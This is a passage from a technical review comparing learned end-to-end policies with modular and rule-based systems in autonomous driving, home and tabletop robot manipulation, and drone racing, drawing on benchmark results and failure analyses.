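The larger change came from reinforcement learning in simulated traffic. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of such methods, explains that this training exposes a policy to the consequences of its own actions. The policy practises recovering from its own mistakes, which imitation rarely teaches.

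In February 2025, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* reported a score of 93.8 on the reactive Val14 test, against 92.1 for PDM-Closed. Its planner learned without human driving data, through self-play, in which copies of one network learn by driving among each other. The simulator, GIGAFLOW, can generate 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors, and the network trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. PDM-Closed had led for less than two years before it was overtaken by a general method that uses large amounts of computation, as one would expect from Sutton's Bitter Lesson.

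Evidence published two months later was more mixed. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a small network by reinforcement learning. It scored 90.6 on the reactive test, the best result among the learned planners they ran but still slightly below PDM-Closed. On another simulator, CARLA, a rule-based planner scored 73 and CaRL 64, although the rule-based planner had access to details of the upcoming scenario that no real car would have. CaRL took 14 milliseconds per decision, compared with 104 for PDM-Closed. A later comparison lists CaRL at 93.1 on the reactive test, perhaps from a longer training run.

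By July 2026, Wu and colleagues had reached 94.2 on Val14 with TerraZero, a planner trained through self-play. The same network scored 70.9 on interPlan, far above PDM-Closed's 42. This was a big improvement for a purely learned planner, but below the 74 that *RAD-LAD* had reported for its hybrid in March.

*DriveZero* (2026), a September report from the carmaker Xiaomi, has the broadest comparison. Its planner, DriveRL, learned from scratch in about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. DriveRL took its starting scenes and goals from recorded drives but didn't learn by imitating them. The report also includes results for a version that searches through alternative actions before each decision. These are the closed-loop scores on three sets of scenarios.

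| Scenarios and traffic | Recorded human drive | PDM-Closed | DriveRL | DriveRL with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14, non-reactive | 93.5 | 92.8 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| Val14, reactive | 80.3 | 92.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| Test14-hard, non-reactive | 86.0 | 65.1 | 90.0 | 91.1 |
| Test14-hard, reactive | 68.8 | 75.2 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Test14-random, non-reactive | 94.0 | 90.1 | 94.5 | 95.9 |
| Test14-random, reactive | 75.9 | 91.6 | 95.0 | 95.1 |
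| Mean | 83.1 | 84.5 | 93.0 | 93.6 |

DriveRL leads PDM-Closed by only about two points on the ordinary scenes of Val14. On the hard set, it leads by 25 points in non-reactive traffic and 14 in reactive traffic.

DriveRL also outscores the recorded human drives on all six tests, but that doesn't mean it drives better than people. In the reactive tests, the other vehicles depart from their recorded behavior, but the replayed human car doesn't react to them and sometimes hits them. The non-reactive tests are a fairer comparison, and in those DriveRL without search leads by 0.5 to 4 points. Even there, the score penalizes human drivers for speeding, which they often do.

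Learned planners have also made progress without perfect information. Xiaomi's researchers trained a second network, DriveZero, to reproduce DriveRL's paths from camera images alone. On NAVSIM, a benchmark of short simulated drives from real scenes, its best version scored 95.3, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers and 89.1 for PDM-Closed, even though PDM-Closed had perfect object lists. However, NAVSIM is non-reactive, and its camera planners commit to one path rather than driving continuously. On HUGSIM, where a planner has to keep driving from simulated camera images, DriveZero scored 46.6 out of 100, which was 8.1 points above the previous best but still low.

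Xiaomi has put DriveRL in a small fleet of cars and demonstrated it on a crowded city street. This shows that the planner can work outside a simulator, but a demonstration provides very little evidence about rare accidents.

### The hand-written parts that survive

None of these learned planners contains a rule for following the car ahead, but engineers still hand-coded much of the simulation they train in. DriveRL trains among IDM vehicles, a few of which brake hard at random so that it learns to cope. TerraZero's training traffic includes IDM vehicles and others that plan in the style of PDM-Closed. Its designers also scripted construction zones, crossing pedestrians and traffic lights. *TerraTransfer++* (2026), which builds on TerraZero, uses no recorded trajectories, but it relies on detailed maps and a hand-coded procedure that gives each car a goal 20 to 100 metres ahead.

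People also write DriveRL's reward. It loses 1 point for a collision and typically 2 or more for leaving the road, and either event ends the drive. It gains half a point for reaching a goal. At each step it also earns a small amount that depends on six measures multiplied together, including comfort, speeding and time to collision, so a smooth ride can't make up for dangerous driving.

Later work has reused PDM-Closed's scoring function. NAVSIM's designers based their metric on it, and DriveZero learns to predict its components to choose among 64 candidate paths. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) similarly uses rule-based systems as teachers to judge the paths that a network proposes. The search version of DriveRL works much like PDM-Closed. It samples up to 64 actions, simulates each for five steps, scores them and picks one, but a network suggests the actions and estimates how well things will go after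 the simulation stops. This search added 0.56 points to the average.

### From faulty rules to faulty rewards

Hand-written rewards can go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. Jaeger and colleagues studied an earlier reward, from a planner called Roach, that gave the car credit for moving at the ideal speed. The ideal speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car got full credit. Some networks learned to wait at green lights until the lights turned red again. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that its networks also exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

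If a rule-based planner ignores stop signs, an engineer can add a rule and check the code. With a learned planner, the engineer changes the reward, retrains the network and tests whether its behaviour has changed. Making the reward more detailed doesn't always help. When Jaeger and colleagues quadrupled the amount of data in each training update, the score on CARLA with Roach's detailed reward fell from 34 to 2. With their simpler reward, which mainly pays for completing the route, it rose from 21 to 38. This is a small example of Sutton's complaint that built-in knowledge gets in the way of using more computation.

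nuPlan's closed-loop score doesn't measure red-light compliance, so a score of 93.6 isn't direct evidence that a planner obeys red lights. PDM-Closed has an explicit rule for them, but DriveRL's reward has no term for them. A newer version of NAVSIM does measure compliance, and there DriveRL's rate was 99.6% in the first stage and 98.1% in the harder second stage, almost the same as PDM-Closed's. DriveRL seems to have learned the behaviour indirectly. A safety case would need to establish how reliably it obeys red lights, while an assessor of PDM-Closed could start by reading the rule.

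Another difficulty with self-play is that copies of one network can develop habits that people don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such policies may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with human drivers. nuPlan can't reveal much of this, because IDM controls all its reactive vehicles. Xiaomi's team found that self-play made little difference to DriveRL's benchmark score, but still used it for the real cars because real drivers respond differently from simulated ones.

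### What each planner leaves to inspect

After a crash in simulation, an engineer can replay PDM-Closed's decision and see its forecasts, its 15 proposals and the score of each. If the planner forecast that a cyclist would ride straight on and the cyclist turned, the forecast was at fault. If every proposal led to a collision, the planner had too few options. The replay shows the engineer what to change, but it doesn't prove that the planner is safe, because the forecasts are only guesses.

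DriveRL gives investigators less to examine, though more than its training method might suggest. In Xiaomi's cars, separate modules still give it a list of nearby objects and a map, so investigators could check whether perception or planning failed. The search version could also log the actions it considered and their scores, but investigators couldn't see why the network preferred one action to another. DriveZero removes the object list as well. It produces candidate paths with predicted scores for collisions and comfort, but a network estimates those scores, and they may be wrong for the same reason as the path.

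Benchmark results are a very small part of what a safety case needs for either kind of planner. Val14 contains less than five hours of driving. PDM-Closed caused a collision in about 2% of Val14's scenarios, and TerraZero in about 1%. Even if a planner had no collisions in 1,118 scenarios, by the rule of three we could only be 95% confident that its collision rate was below 0.27% per 15 seconds of similar driving.

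## Robots in homes and on tabletops: modular systems against end-to-end policies

Planners in the nuPlan contest received a correct list of every object around the car. A robot in a home has to build that list from camera images, and the list will contain mistakes. Even so, modular systems have beaten end-to-end policies in several direct comparisons on real robots, first at finding objects in unfamiliar homes and more recently at moving objects on tables. Most components of these modular systems are trained networks, but engineers wrote the planners and interfaces by hand, and the comparisons mainly test those hand-written parts.

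### Finding a couch in an unfamiliar home

In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) tested three systems on a small wheeled robot in six homes. They gave the robot no map and told it to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. At each step it could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees or stop. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within a metre of the right kind of object, with no more than 200 steps and 20 collisions. Each system made 60 runs, and the experiments took about 45 hours in total.

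Two of the systems shared nearly all their parts. A pretrained network labelled the objects in each image, and a depth camera measured how far away they were. The program used this information to build a semantic map, a top-down grid of 5-centimetre squares that recorded obstacles, explored areas and the location of each kind of object. A conventional path planner steered the robot towards a goal on the map and replanned after every step. The classical system used a hand-written rule that always set the nearest unexplored area as the goal. The modular learning system replaced that rule with a network, trained by reinforcement learning on simulated homes, that picked a likely place to look for the target object. Both systems headed straight for the target once it appeared on the map.

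The third system was end-to-end. Its network turned images, depth readings and object labels directly into movements, without a map or a planner.

| System | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| Modular learning | 81% | 90% |

The two end-to-end figures come from different versions of the network. The team first tried four versions in one home. The version that scored 77% in simulation failed all ten of its real runs. The version they chose for the full study scored only 48% in simulation but succeeded in three of ten real runs. It used the robot's own camera settings and an object-labelling network trained on real photographs, and it learned by imitation alone. The fair comparison is therefore that version's drop from 48% in simulation to 23% in the full study's real runs. Simulation scores were also a misleading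 basis for choosing a version, since anyone relying on them would have picked the one that failed every real run.

The advantage of learned exploration over the hand-written rule is less certain. Modular learning succeeded in 54 runs and the classical system in 48, a difference that chance could easily produce. In one search for a couch, modular learning took 84 steps, while the classical system took 181 and went through the kitchen on the way. The end-to-end robot hit its limit of 20 collisions before it got to the couch. Across all runs it succeeded 14 times, too far below the other two systems for chance to explain.

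### How the map shielded the planner

Gervet and colleagues measured how much the visual differences between simulated and real rooms affect object recognition. A labelling network trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on a standard accuracy measure in simulation but 0.10 on real images. An end-to-end network has the same difficulty at every step, so its errors can build up over a long run.

The semantic map shows a couch as a patch of squares marked "couch", whether the home is real or simulated. The exploration network received only this map, so its input in a real home was much like its input in training, and most of the distribution shift did not affect its decisions. Engineers could also swap in a labelling network trained on real photographs without retraining anything else.

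This doesn't prove that the modular system transferred well because it was modular. An end-to-end network that received only labelled images, without the original colours and textures, might have transferred well too. Gervet and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test one.

The map also helped the team find out why runs failed. Depth-sensing errors caused five of modular learning's six failures. Noise near a doorway could make the door look blocked on the map, so the planner, though working correctly, never sent the robot into the room. Mirrors and televisions also produced false distances. In simulation, where depth readings were perfect, more than half the failures came from mislabelled objects, a problem that caused no failures in the real homes. Engineers who based a hazard list on the simulated failures would have missed depth-sensing errors, the main cause of failure in the real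 homes.

### The end-to-end reply: realistic motion

Simulators differ from real homes in how the robot moves, as well as in the images it receives. Bono, Poirier and colleagues point out in *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments* that navigation simulators usually move the robot instantly from one position to the next. A real robot takes time to speed up and slow down, and unless it stops between commands, it keeps moving while its computer works out the next one. The team recorded how their robot responded to commands, fitted a simple model of its acceleration and braking, and added this model to the simulator.

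They tested the agents on an easier task, reaching given coordinates in an office. The end-to-end agent trained with the motion model succeeded in 8 of 20 real runs, while two agents trained without it succeeded in 3 and 4. Training with the motion model roughly doubled the success rate, but the same agent reached the goal every time in a simulation of that office, so most of the gap between simulation and reality remained. Accurate models of motion matter even more in drone racing, where learned policies have beaten engineered pipelines.

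Bono and colleagues then trained their agent further on a scan of the building and compared it with a conventional planner that had a map of the office in advance. The planner reached the goal in 80% of runs and the agent in 55%. But the success rate didn't account for collisions, and the planner had many more of them. In one example, a planner using a laser that scanned at a single height failed to detect a stool, hit it and dragged it away. The learned agent steered around thin furniture and people, although there were no people in its training. For a safety case, those collisions could matter more than the planner's 25-point lead.

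Engineers could explicitly set how much clearance the planner kept from obstacles. Low values made the robot hit tables, and high values left the planner unable to find a path through doors. The end-to-end agent also needed some hand-coded rules. The team programmed it to reverse for two seconds if an obstacle had blocked it for five, and cleared its memory every ten seconds because it tended to abandon a doorway after being blocked once.

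### How TiPToP moves objects

Much recent research on robot manipulation (handling objects) has gone into vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that take images and an instruction and output robot movements. Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a modular alternative, *TiPToP*, which combines pretrained networks with a planner and uses no robot demonstrations. They compared it with π0.5-DROID, a VLA that its makers had fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations with the same type of robot arm.

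In one of the team's examples, the instruction is "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray". The table holds two trays, two packets of peanut butter crackers, several similar snacks and a drinks can that blocks access to one packet.

TiPToP begins with perception. A camera on the robot's wrist takes one pair of images, from which one network estimates depth and another proposes ways to grip the objects. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a vision-language model from Google, labels the objects and turns the instruction into a symbolic goal of having the left crackers on the left tray and the right crackers on the right tray. Another network outlines each object. Hand-written code then encloses each object in a convex hull, the shape a tightly stretched sheet would make around it.

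The next stage is task-and-motion planning, which searches for a sequence of actions together with the arm movements needed to carry it out. The planner first lists possible sequences, such as picking up a packet and placing it on a tray, without specifying grips, positions or arm postures. It then generates many candidates for these at once and adjusts them until the objects don't collide and each one rests stably. In the example, every grip on the left packet fails because of the can, so the planner tries a longer sequence in which the arm first moves the can. A separate motion planner computes the arm's path.

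Finally, a controller moves the arm along that path with an error of at most 5 millimetres. TiPToP takes no more pictures, so it can't respond if an object slips or somebody moves it. π0.5-DROID keeps taking pictures and updating its movements as it works.

### Who won, and who ran the trials

The two systems attempted 28 tabletop scenes, with five or ten trials each. An evaluation team at the University of Pennsylvania ran 15 scenes on its own robot. Shen and colleagues call this team external, although its members are also co-authors. TiPToP's developers ran eight scenes on their robot, and a co-author at MIT ran five in simulation. Each cell of this table lists TiPToP's successes first and π0.5-DROID's second.

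| Type of scene | Pennsylvania team | Developers | Simulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 and 5 of 5 | 5 and 3 of 5 | 14 and 19 of 30 | 22 and 27 of 40 |
| With distracting objects | 12 and 9 of 25 | 10 and 3 of 10 | 5 and 0 of 10 | 27 and 12 of 45 |
| Semantic | 26 and 10 of 40 | none | none | 26 and 10 of 40 |
| Several steps | 1 and 3 of 5 | 13 and 3 of 25 | 9 and 0 of 10 | 23 and 6 of 40 |
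| All | 42 and 27 of 75 | 28 and 9 of 40 | 28 and 19 of 50 | 98 and 55 of 165 |

TiPToP won overall, by 59% to 33%. Its lead was 48 percentage points in the developers' trials but only 20 in the Pennsylvania team's. Some of that difference comes from the choice of scenes, because the developers ran most of the multi-step tasks. The Pennsylvania team's best evidence is on semantic scenes, where instructions such as "pick up the largest toy" require some reasoning about the objects. TiPToP handles the instruction separately, using a vision-language model, and it succeeded more than twice as often on these scenes. The evidence on multi-step tasks comes almost entirely from the developers and the simulation.

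π0.5-DROID did better on simple scenes, and the reasons are easy to trace. A convex hull fills in the hollow side of a banana, so TiPToP's model of the object was wrong, and it never managed to put a simulated banana in a bin. The VLA did so nine times out of ten. When the task was to put red cubes on a plate, the VLA could try again after a cube slipped and succeeded in all five trials, while TiPToP succeeded in one.

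MolmoSpaces, a separate simulated benchmark of household tasks, provides a broader comparison. TiPToP averaged a 46.1% success rate across nine pick-up and placement tasks, with 1,000 episodes of each. An episode counted as a success if the robot met the goal at any moment, even if it no longer met it at the end. TiPToP scored highest among the systems that had not trained on data from the benchmark's simulators. The next best of these was WALL-OSS-0.5, a newer VLA, with 41.3%, while π0.5-DROID scored 13.6%. MolmoBot, a VLA that had trained on such data, scored 60.1%.

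These results make TiPToP's win over π0.5-DROID look less decisive. A newer VLA came within five points of TiPToP and beat it at plain picking, by 73.8% to 68.7% on one task. Training on the right kind of data was enough to put a learned policy well ahead. TiPToP kept first place on one task, placing an object next to another, where a planner can directly work out a position that meets the requirement. It scored 38.0% on that task, and MolmoBot scored 28.7%.

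### Fifty-five failures, sorted by module

Shen and colleagues ran another 173 trials on their own robot and traced each of the 55 failures to a part of the system.

| Where the failure began | Failures | What typically went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 31 | The arm missed the object or held it insecurely |
| Scene completion | 13 | The estimated shape was too large or too small, and the arm hit something |
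| Vision-language model | 6 | The model missed an object or marked it in the wrong place |
| Planner | 5 | The planner found no workable plan in time |

Engineers can use the failure counts to see which improvements would help most. TiPToP succeeded in 118 of the 173 trials, or 68%. Preventing every grasping failure would raise that rate to at most 86%. Perfect shape estimates would raise it to at most 76%, and a perfect planner to at most 71%. The actual gains would be smaller, because some of those trials would then fail at a later step.

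Engineers can also replace only the faulty part. The team added an optional network that reconstructs each object's full shape, including its hollows, in about ten seconds. For grasping, they propose having the robot take new images and replan after it moves each object. A VLA has no separate part to replace, so a similar repair would mean retraining it.

The audit has limits. A failure can have more than one cause, but the developers had to choose one. If the arm drops a cube, they could blame the network that proposed the grip or the decision to carry out the plan without looking again. The record also doesn't show why the grasping network gave a bad grip a high score.

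The planner caused only 9% of the failures, and it is also the easiest part to verify. It checks the arm's path for collisions, but only against the shapes that perception supplies. The convex hull is cautious in that it is usually larger than the object. But the camera views the scene from only one position, so the hull can leave out parts of the object that are hidden from it.

The engineers also had to weaken the check. Oversized hulls often overlapped at the start, so the planner detected false collisions and didn't move the robot. The team made it ignore those collisions and loosen its collision limits step by step when it couldn't find a path. These changes helped the robot finish its tasks, but "collision-free" now covers some paths that the original check would have rejected. A safety case for a robot near people would need to state which limit applied. It would also need to address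 the risk of a hand entering the workspace later, which a robot that looks only once can't detect.

### Does the Towers of Hanoi favour planning?

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues at Tufts University (2026) report a much wider gap between planning and a VLA. A simulated robot arm had to solve the Towers of Hanoi with blocks, moving a stack from one place to another, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one. The team compared π0, an earlier VLA from the same family as π0.5, with a system that combines a conventional symbolic planner and small learned controllers.

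| | Planner with learned controllers | VLA | VLA given a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one block | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Three-block puzzle | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four-block puzzle, absent from training | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy used in training | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |

Fine-tuning the VLA for this task took about 40 hours on one graphics processor and used 19 kilowatt-hours, roughly 80 times as much energy as training the other system, which took 34 minutes.

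The puzzle suits a symbolic planner because its rules are complete and exact, it has few pieces, and a textbook algorithm can solve it. Few household jobs are like that. However, this system inferred the rules from 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves, helped by human labels for the situations in them, rather than having the rules coded by hand. None of those demonstrations showed a complete solution, while the VLA trained on 300 longer demonstrations, half of them full solutions of the three-block puzzle.

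Planning also explains less of the three-block result than one might expect. A puzzle with *n* blocks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so three blocks need seven. If each move succeeds with probability 0.87 and the moves are independent, the chance of completing all seven is 0.87⁷, or 38%, close to the VLA's actual 34%. The other system's success rate of 0.99 per move gives 0.99⁷, or 93%, close to its actual 95%. So a small difference in how reliably each system moves a block could produce nearly the whole gap, even if both always chose the right move. The calculation is rough because the VLA's errors weren't independent. Many runs failed within the first two moves, and most of the rest finished.

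Duggan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from watching the failures, which they attribute mainly to imprecise movements. The version of the VLA that received correct plans still never finished a puzzle, so it needed better control more than it needed a planner. The rival system's learned controllers had an easier task because a separate detector gave them each block's position relative to the gripper, just as the map made the learned part's task easier in the homes.

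Explicit planning clearly helped with four blocks. The planner computed a new 15-move solution, while both VLAs seemed to repeat the movements for three blocks. Even the VLA given correct instructions tended to carry the first block to the wrong platform.

One flaw in the comparison is that the team trained the VLA with a default setting meant for a different format of movement data. They report that turning it off didn't change the overall pattern. But a better-tuned or newer VLA might have moved single blocks more reliably, and by the calculation above, that alone would have raised its score a lot.

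### A learned model that solves the puzzle by search

In October 2026, Xu, Wang and colleagues solved a physical four-disk version of the puzzle without a symbolic planner on the robot (*Vector-Quantized World Model*, 2026). They trained a world model, a set of networks that predicts how a scene will change. The networks learned from "play" data, which records short series of moves rather than complete solutions.

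The method first converts every recorded image into a list of numbers. It then selects a limited set of these lists as landmarks, so that a learned controller can get from any recorded situation to at least one landmark within a fixed number of steps. A network predicts which landmarks can follow each one. To solve a puzzle, the system runs breadth-first search, which checks every route with one transition between landmarks, then every route with two, and so on, until it reaches the landmark for the goal. The controller then moves the arm from landmark to landmark, using the camera to correct errors. The search takes under a second to find a solution that the arm needs about five minutes to carry out.

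The system completed the puzzle in all 18 trials after training on play data. π0.5, trained on short pieces of play, completed 3% of the puzzle on average. It reached 23% with demonstrations of full solutions, although it handled single moves perfectly. Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts video and movements together, reached 5% with play data and 76% with full demonstrations.

The Tufts study combined an explicit set of symbols and rules with an explicit search. In this result, the robot didn't need the symbols and rules for the puzzle, but it still benefited greatly from the search. That fits Sutton's Bitter Lesson and the case for structure equally well.

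Hand-coded structure still shaped the training data. A symbolic planner generated only legal moves for the recordings, and a pre-programmed routine carried them out. The team also made the search exclude any transition that the model classified as absent from the recordings. The robot's program had no rule against putting a large disk on a small one, but the robot avoided the move because the recordings contained no examples of it.

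Xu and colleagues also compared ways of choosing landmarks in a simulated version of the puzzle. Choosing landmarks by what the controller could reach gave a success rate of about 90%, while choosing them only because their lists of numbers were close gave 40%. An interface like this helps only if the controller can act on the landmarks it receives.

The landmarks can also be inspected. Each comes from a recorded image, so an engineer could look up the images along a route to see the robot's planned moves. The set of landmarks is finite, so in principle someone could check that every predicted transition is legal. That would verify the plan, but it wouldn't show that the arm will carry it out.

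### Two benchmarks where structure helps less

Two simulated benchmarks from November 2026 test modular systems and VLAs on a wider range of tasks. *GeoMind* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robots understand where things are, for example with requests for the second of several identical blocks in a row, or for a block that has since swapped places with another. Six learned policies scored from 11.3% to 26.4%, and two modular systems, each tested with three different vision-language models, scored from 4.0% to 16.9%.

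A scripted controller given the correct target by the simulator scored 99.3%, so hand-coded movement was good enough for these tasks, and the modular systems must have failed mostly because they picked or located the wrong target. Wang and colleagues show examples in which an error in locating an object passes to the planner and then to the arm. Switching the vision-language model from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised one modular system's score from 4.0% to 16.9%, with the rest of its design unchanged. The ranking may not last, because all of the vision-language models were well behind the best available by then and none of the policies had any training on the benchmark.

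*Mind2Act World* has 30 tasks for a two-armed robot. In *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide them into tasks that depend on memory, tasks that depend on precise or well-timed movement, and tasks that combine the two. They compared six end-to-end policies, fine-tuned on 4,500 demonstrations, with three general-purpose models that had no such training. The general-purpose models worked as agents that received camera images and called a tool to move a gripper to a chosen position, and conventional motion planning worked out the path. The table gives success rates for the agents and three of the policies.

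| System | Type | Memory | Movement | Combined | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Agent | 52.7% | 39.0% | 12.0% | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Agent | 11.0% | 8.7% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Gemini-4-Argon | Agent | 4.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 4.7% |
| InternW0 | End-to-end | 5.4% | 17.6% | 3.0% | 8.7% |
| X-VLA | End-to-end | 1.0% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| π0.5 | End-to-end | 3.5% | 12.0% | 3.6% | 6.4% |

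GPT-6 Astra, the model that won NetHack, was far ahead of the other two agents, which used the same tools and motion planner but did no better than the end-to-end policies. The structure therefore can't explain the lead by itself. Astra is a much more capable model and made better use of it.

The conditions also favoured the agents. The simulator paused while a model was computing, and agents had four times as much simulated time to finish. GPT-6 Astra took about nine seconds per decision on the movement tasks. In one of these, the hardest level allows only 2.6 seconds to press a button after it lights up. The agent succeeded in 90% of its runs on that task across all levels, which it could not have done if the clock had kept running. End-to-end policies responded in less than half a second. They also did better on some tasks requiring continuous contact. X-VLA folded a cloth in 64% of its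 runs, while GPT-6 Astra never succeeded.

Changes in the scene affected GPT-6 Astra less than the four VLAs. When Huang and colleagues added clutter and changed the lighting and surfaces, its success rate on memory tasks fell only from 54.7% to 50.7%, while the VLAs kept between 28% and 41% of their original success rates on those tasks. No system was close to reliable, though. Across 56,700 runs, every attempt at eight of the 30 tasks failed.

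Huang and colleagues also audited the failures of both agents and end-to-end policies. They first used hand-written rules to compare each failed run with the simulator's record of events, then had a language model review video of the unclear cases, and had people settle those that remained uncertain. They attributed 55% of GPT-6 Astra's failures and 37% of InternW0's to errors of physical execution. So an investigator doesn't always need module boundaries to find out what a robot did wrong. But this audit depends on a simulator that records exactly what happened to every object, and a robot in a real kitchen has no such record.

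The record also covers only the robot's behaviour. In 271 of 300 runs of a cooking task, InternW0 turned on the heat before all the ingredients were in the pot. The mistake is obvious from the record, but the network has no written list of steps that an engineer could reorder.

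## Drone racing: where learning beat the engineered pipeline

Drone racers fly small four-propeller aircraft through a series of square gates, sometimes at more than 100 km/h. Human pilots steer remotely, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. In a 2019 contest for autonomous drones, the two best teams took almost twice as long as a professional pilot. Learned policies have since beaten both engineered controllers and human champions, which makes racing the strongest case against hand-coded structure. Researchers have also run experiments to find out why the learned policies won.

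### Planning a path, then tracking it

The classical pipeline has two stages. In the first, a planner uses a mathematical model of the drone to work out the fastest possible flight through the gates. It produces a trajectory, which lists the position, speed and orientation the drone should have at each moment. Planning can take hours of computing, so engineers do it before the flight.

In the air, a controller keeps the drone on the trajectory, usually by model predictive control. Many times a second, the controller predicts the drone's motion over the next few steps, finds the commands with the lowest cost, sends the first one and starts again. The cost over *N* steps is

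J = Σ ( ‖x_k − x_ref,k‖_Q + ‖u_k − u_ref,k‖_R ).

Here x_k is the drone's predicted state at step k, u_k is the command, "ref" marks the planned values, and Q and R are weights that engineers choose. The cost is zero if the drone is exactly where the plan puts it at the planned time. It has no term for gates or lap time, because the planner has already accounted for those in the trajectory it passes to the controller.

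A less rigid method, contouring control, treats the plan as a path without a timetable. Its controller maximises progress along the path while staying close to it.

### Lap times and success rates

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared both methods with a small network trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, the network's reward was

r(k) = ‖g_k − p_{k−1}‖ − ‖g_k − p_k‖ − b‖ω_k‖,

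where g_k is the centre of the next gate, p is the drone's position, ω is its rotation rate and b is 0.01. A drone that moves from 8 metres to 7.8 metres from the gate earns 0.2, minus a small penalty for rotating. A collision costs 10 points, and finishing the race earns 10.

All three methods used the same simple model of the drone, either for planning or for training. The team tested them in simulation with that model, in simulation with more realistic aerodynamics, and on a real drone. Each cell gives the average lap time and the success rate.

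| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | no laps, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | no laps, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was fastest under the model used to plan the trajectory, but even then it failed more than half the time because the test also varied the starting position, battery and drag. On the real drone, it crashed immediately after launch.

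Engineers can make tracking reliable by planning with less thrust than the motors can deliver. Song and colleagues cite earlier work that did this and succeeded in 100% of runs, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. The learned policy was about 13% quicker but failed in 15% of its real runs. A racing team would probably accept that trade, but a delivery company would not. In a later test on a more powerful drone, the policy completed all 15 laps. Even if the laps were independent, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that the policy's failure rate is below about 18% per lap.

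### Why the trajectory cost performance

Song and colleagues tested two explanations for the learned policy's advantage, one of which was that reinforcement learning is better at optimising. They trained a network to minimise the same tracking objective as the conventional controller, and it tracked the trajectory less accurately. The network and the controller both completed the lap in about 4.9 seconds with the simple model, and both failed with the realistic one.

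The other explanation was that the policy had a better objective. The team used the same learning algorithm to train one network to track the trajectory and another to make progress through the gates. With realistic aerodynamics, only the network trained to make progress got through every gate. Neither network had trained on varied versions of the drone, so such training can't explain the difference.

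A time-optimal trajectory uses all the available thrust all the time. If the battery weakens and the drone falls a metre behind the plan, it has no spare thrust to catch up. Meanwhile, the planned position moves through the gate and turns towards the next one. The controller minimises the distance to that position, and its objective doesn't include the gate's frame, so the drone may cut the corner and hit the frame. A policy trained on gate progress doesn't follow a timed plan. It flies to the gate from wherever it is, and it learns from the collision penalty to leave some room.

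An interface therefore reduces performance when it fixes a decision too early and leaves out the reason for it. The planner chose each position to get through the gates quickly, but the controller received only the positions. Contouring control, which drops the timetable, outperformed tracking on the real drone, as this explanation predicts.

The experiment doesn't show that all planning has this problem. A planner that could recompute the whole trajectory in flight would not have to follow an outdated one. PDM-Closed, the rule-based winner of the 2023 driving contest, chose a new path at every planning step and scored its proposals directly for collisions. Cars also rarely drive at the limit of their motors and tyres, so they usually have some capacity left to correct an error.

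### Swift: a learned policy with an engineered state estimator

Song and colleagues also raced their policy against three champion pilots, and the policy set the fastest lap times. But cameras around the hall gave the policy almost perfect measurements of the drone's position, while the pilots had only their video feed.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system that raced using only onboard sensors. Conventional software estimates the drone's motion from camera images and inertial sensors. This estimate drifts at high speed, so a trained network also finds the corners of the gates, and the software uses a map of the track to calculate the drone's position from them. A Kalman filter, a standard algorithm, combines the two estimates, weighting each by its uncertainty. A learned policy then uses the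 estimated position, speed and orientation to choose the total thrust and rotation rates, the same commands that human pilots give. A conventional controller turns these into motor commands.

Swift is therefore a hybrid. Its designers removed the planned trajectory but kept the state estimate as an interface. The estimate only describes where the drone is, so it doesn't restrict the policy's actions as a trajectory would, though it can still be wrong.

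Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, all champions who had practised on the track for a week. Its best race time was half a second faster than any human's. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and only two from being slower. The policy had no information about its opponent, so it couldn't slow down to protect a lead, as human pilots do.

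The simulated tests in the same study make learning look less robust than Song and colleagues' results do. With realistic aerodynamics or noisy position estimates, a conventional tracking controller and two policies trained by reinforcement learning all failed to complete a lap. The learned policies needed a realistic simulator as well as a good objective. Swift succeeded because the team had recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, measured how the simulator's predictions differed from it, and trained the policy further with those errors included.

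### The 2025 win in Abu Dhabi

The University of Zurich team had organised Swift's races on its own track. In April 2025, a team from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament against human pilots at an independently organised competition in Abu Dhabi. The organisers supplied the drones, allowed only one camera and banned external tracking systems. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe the winning system in *MonoRace*.

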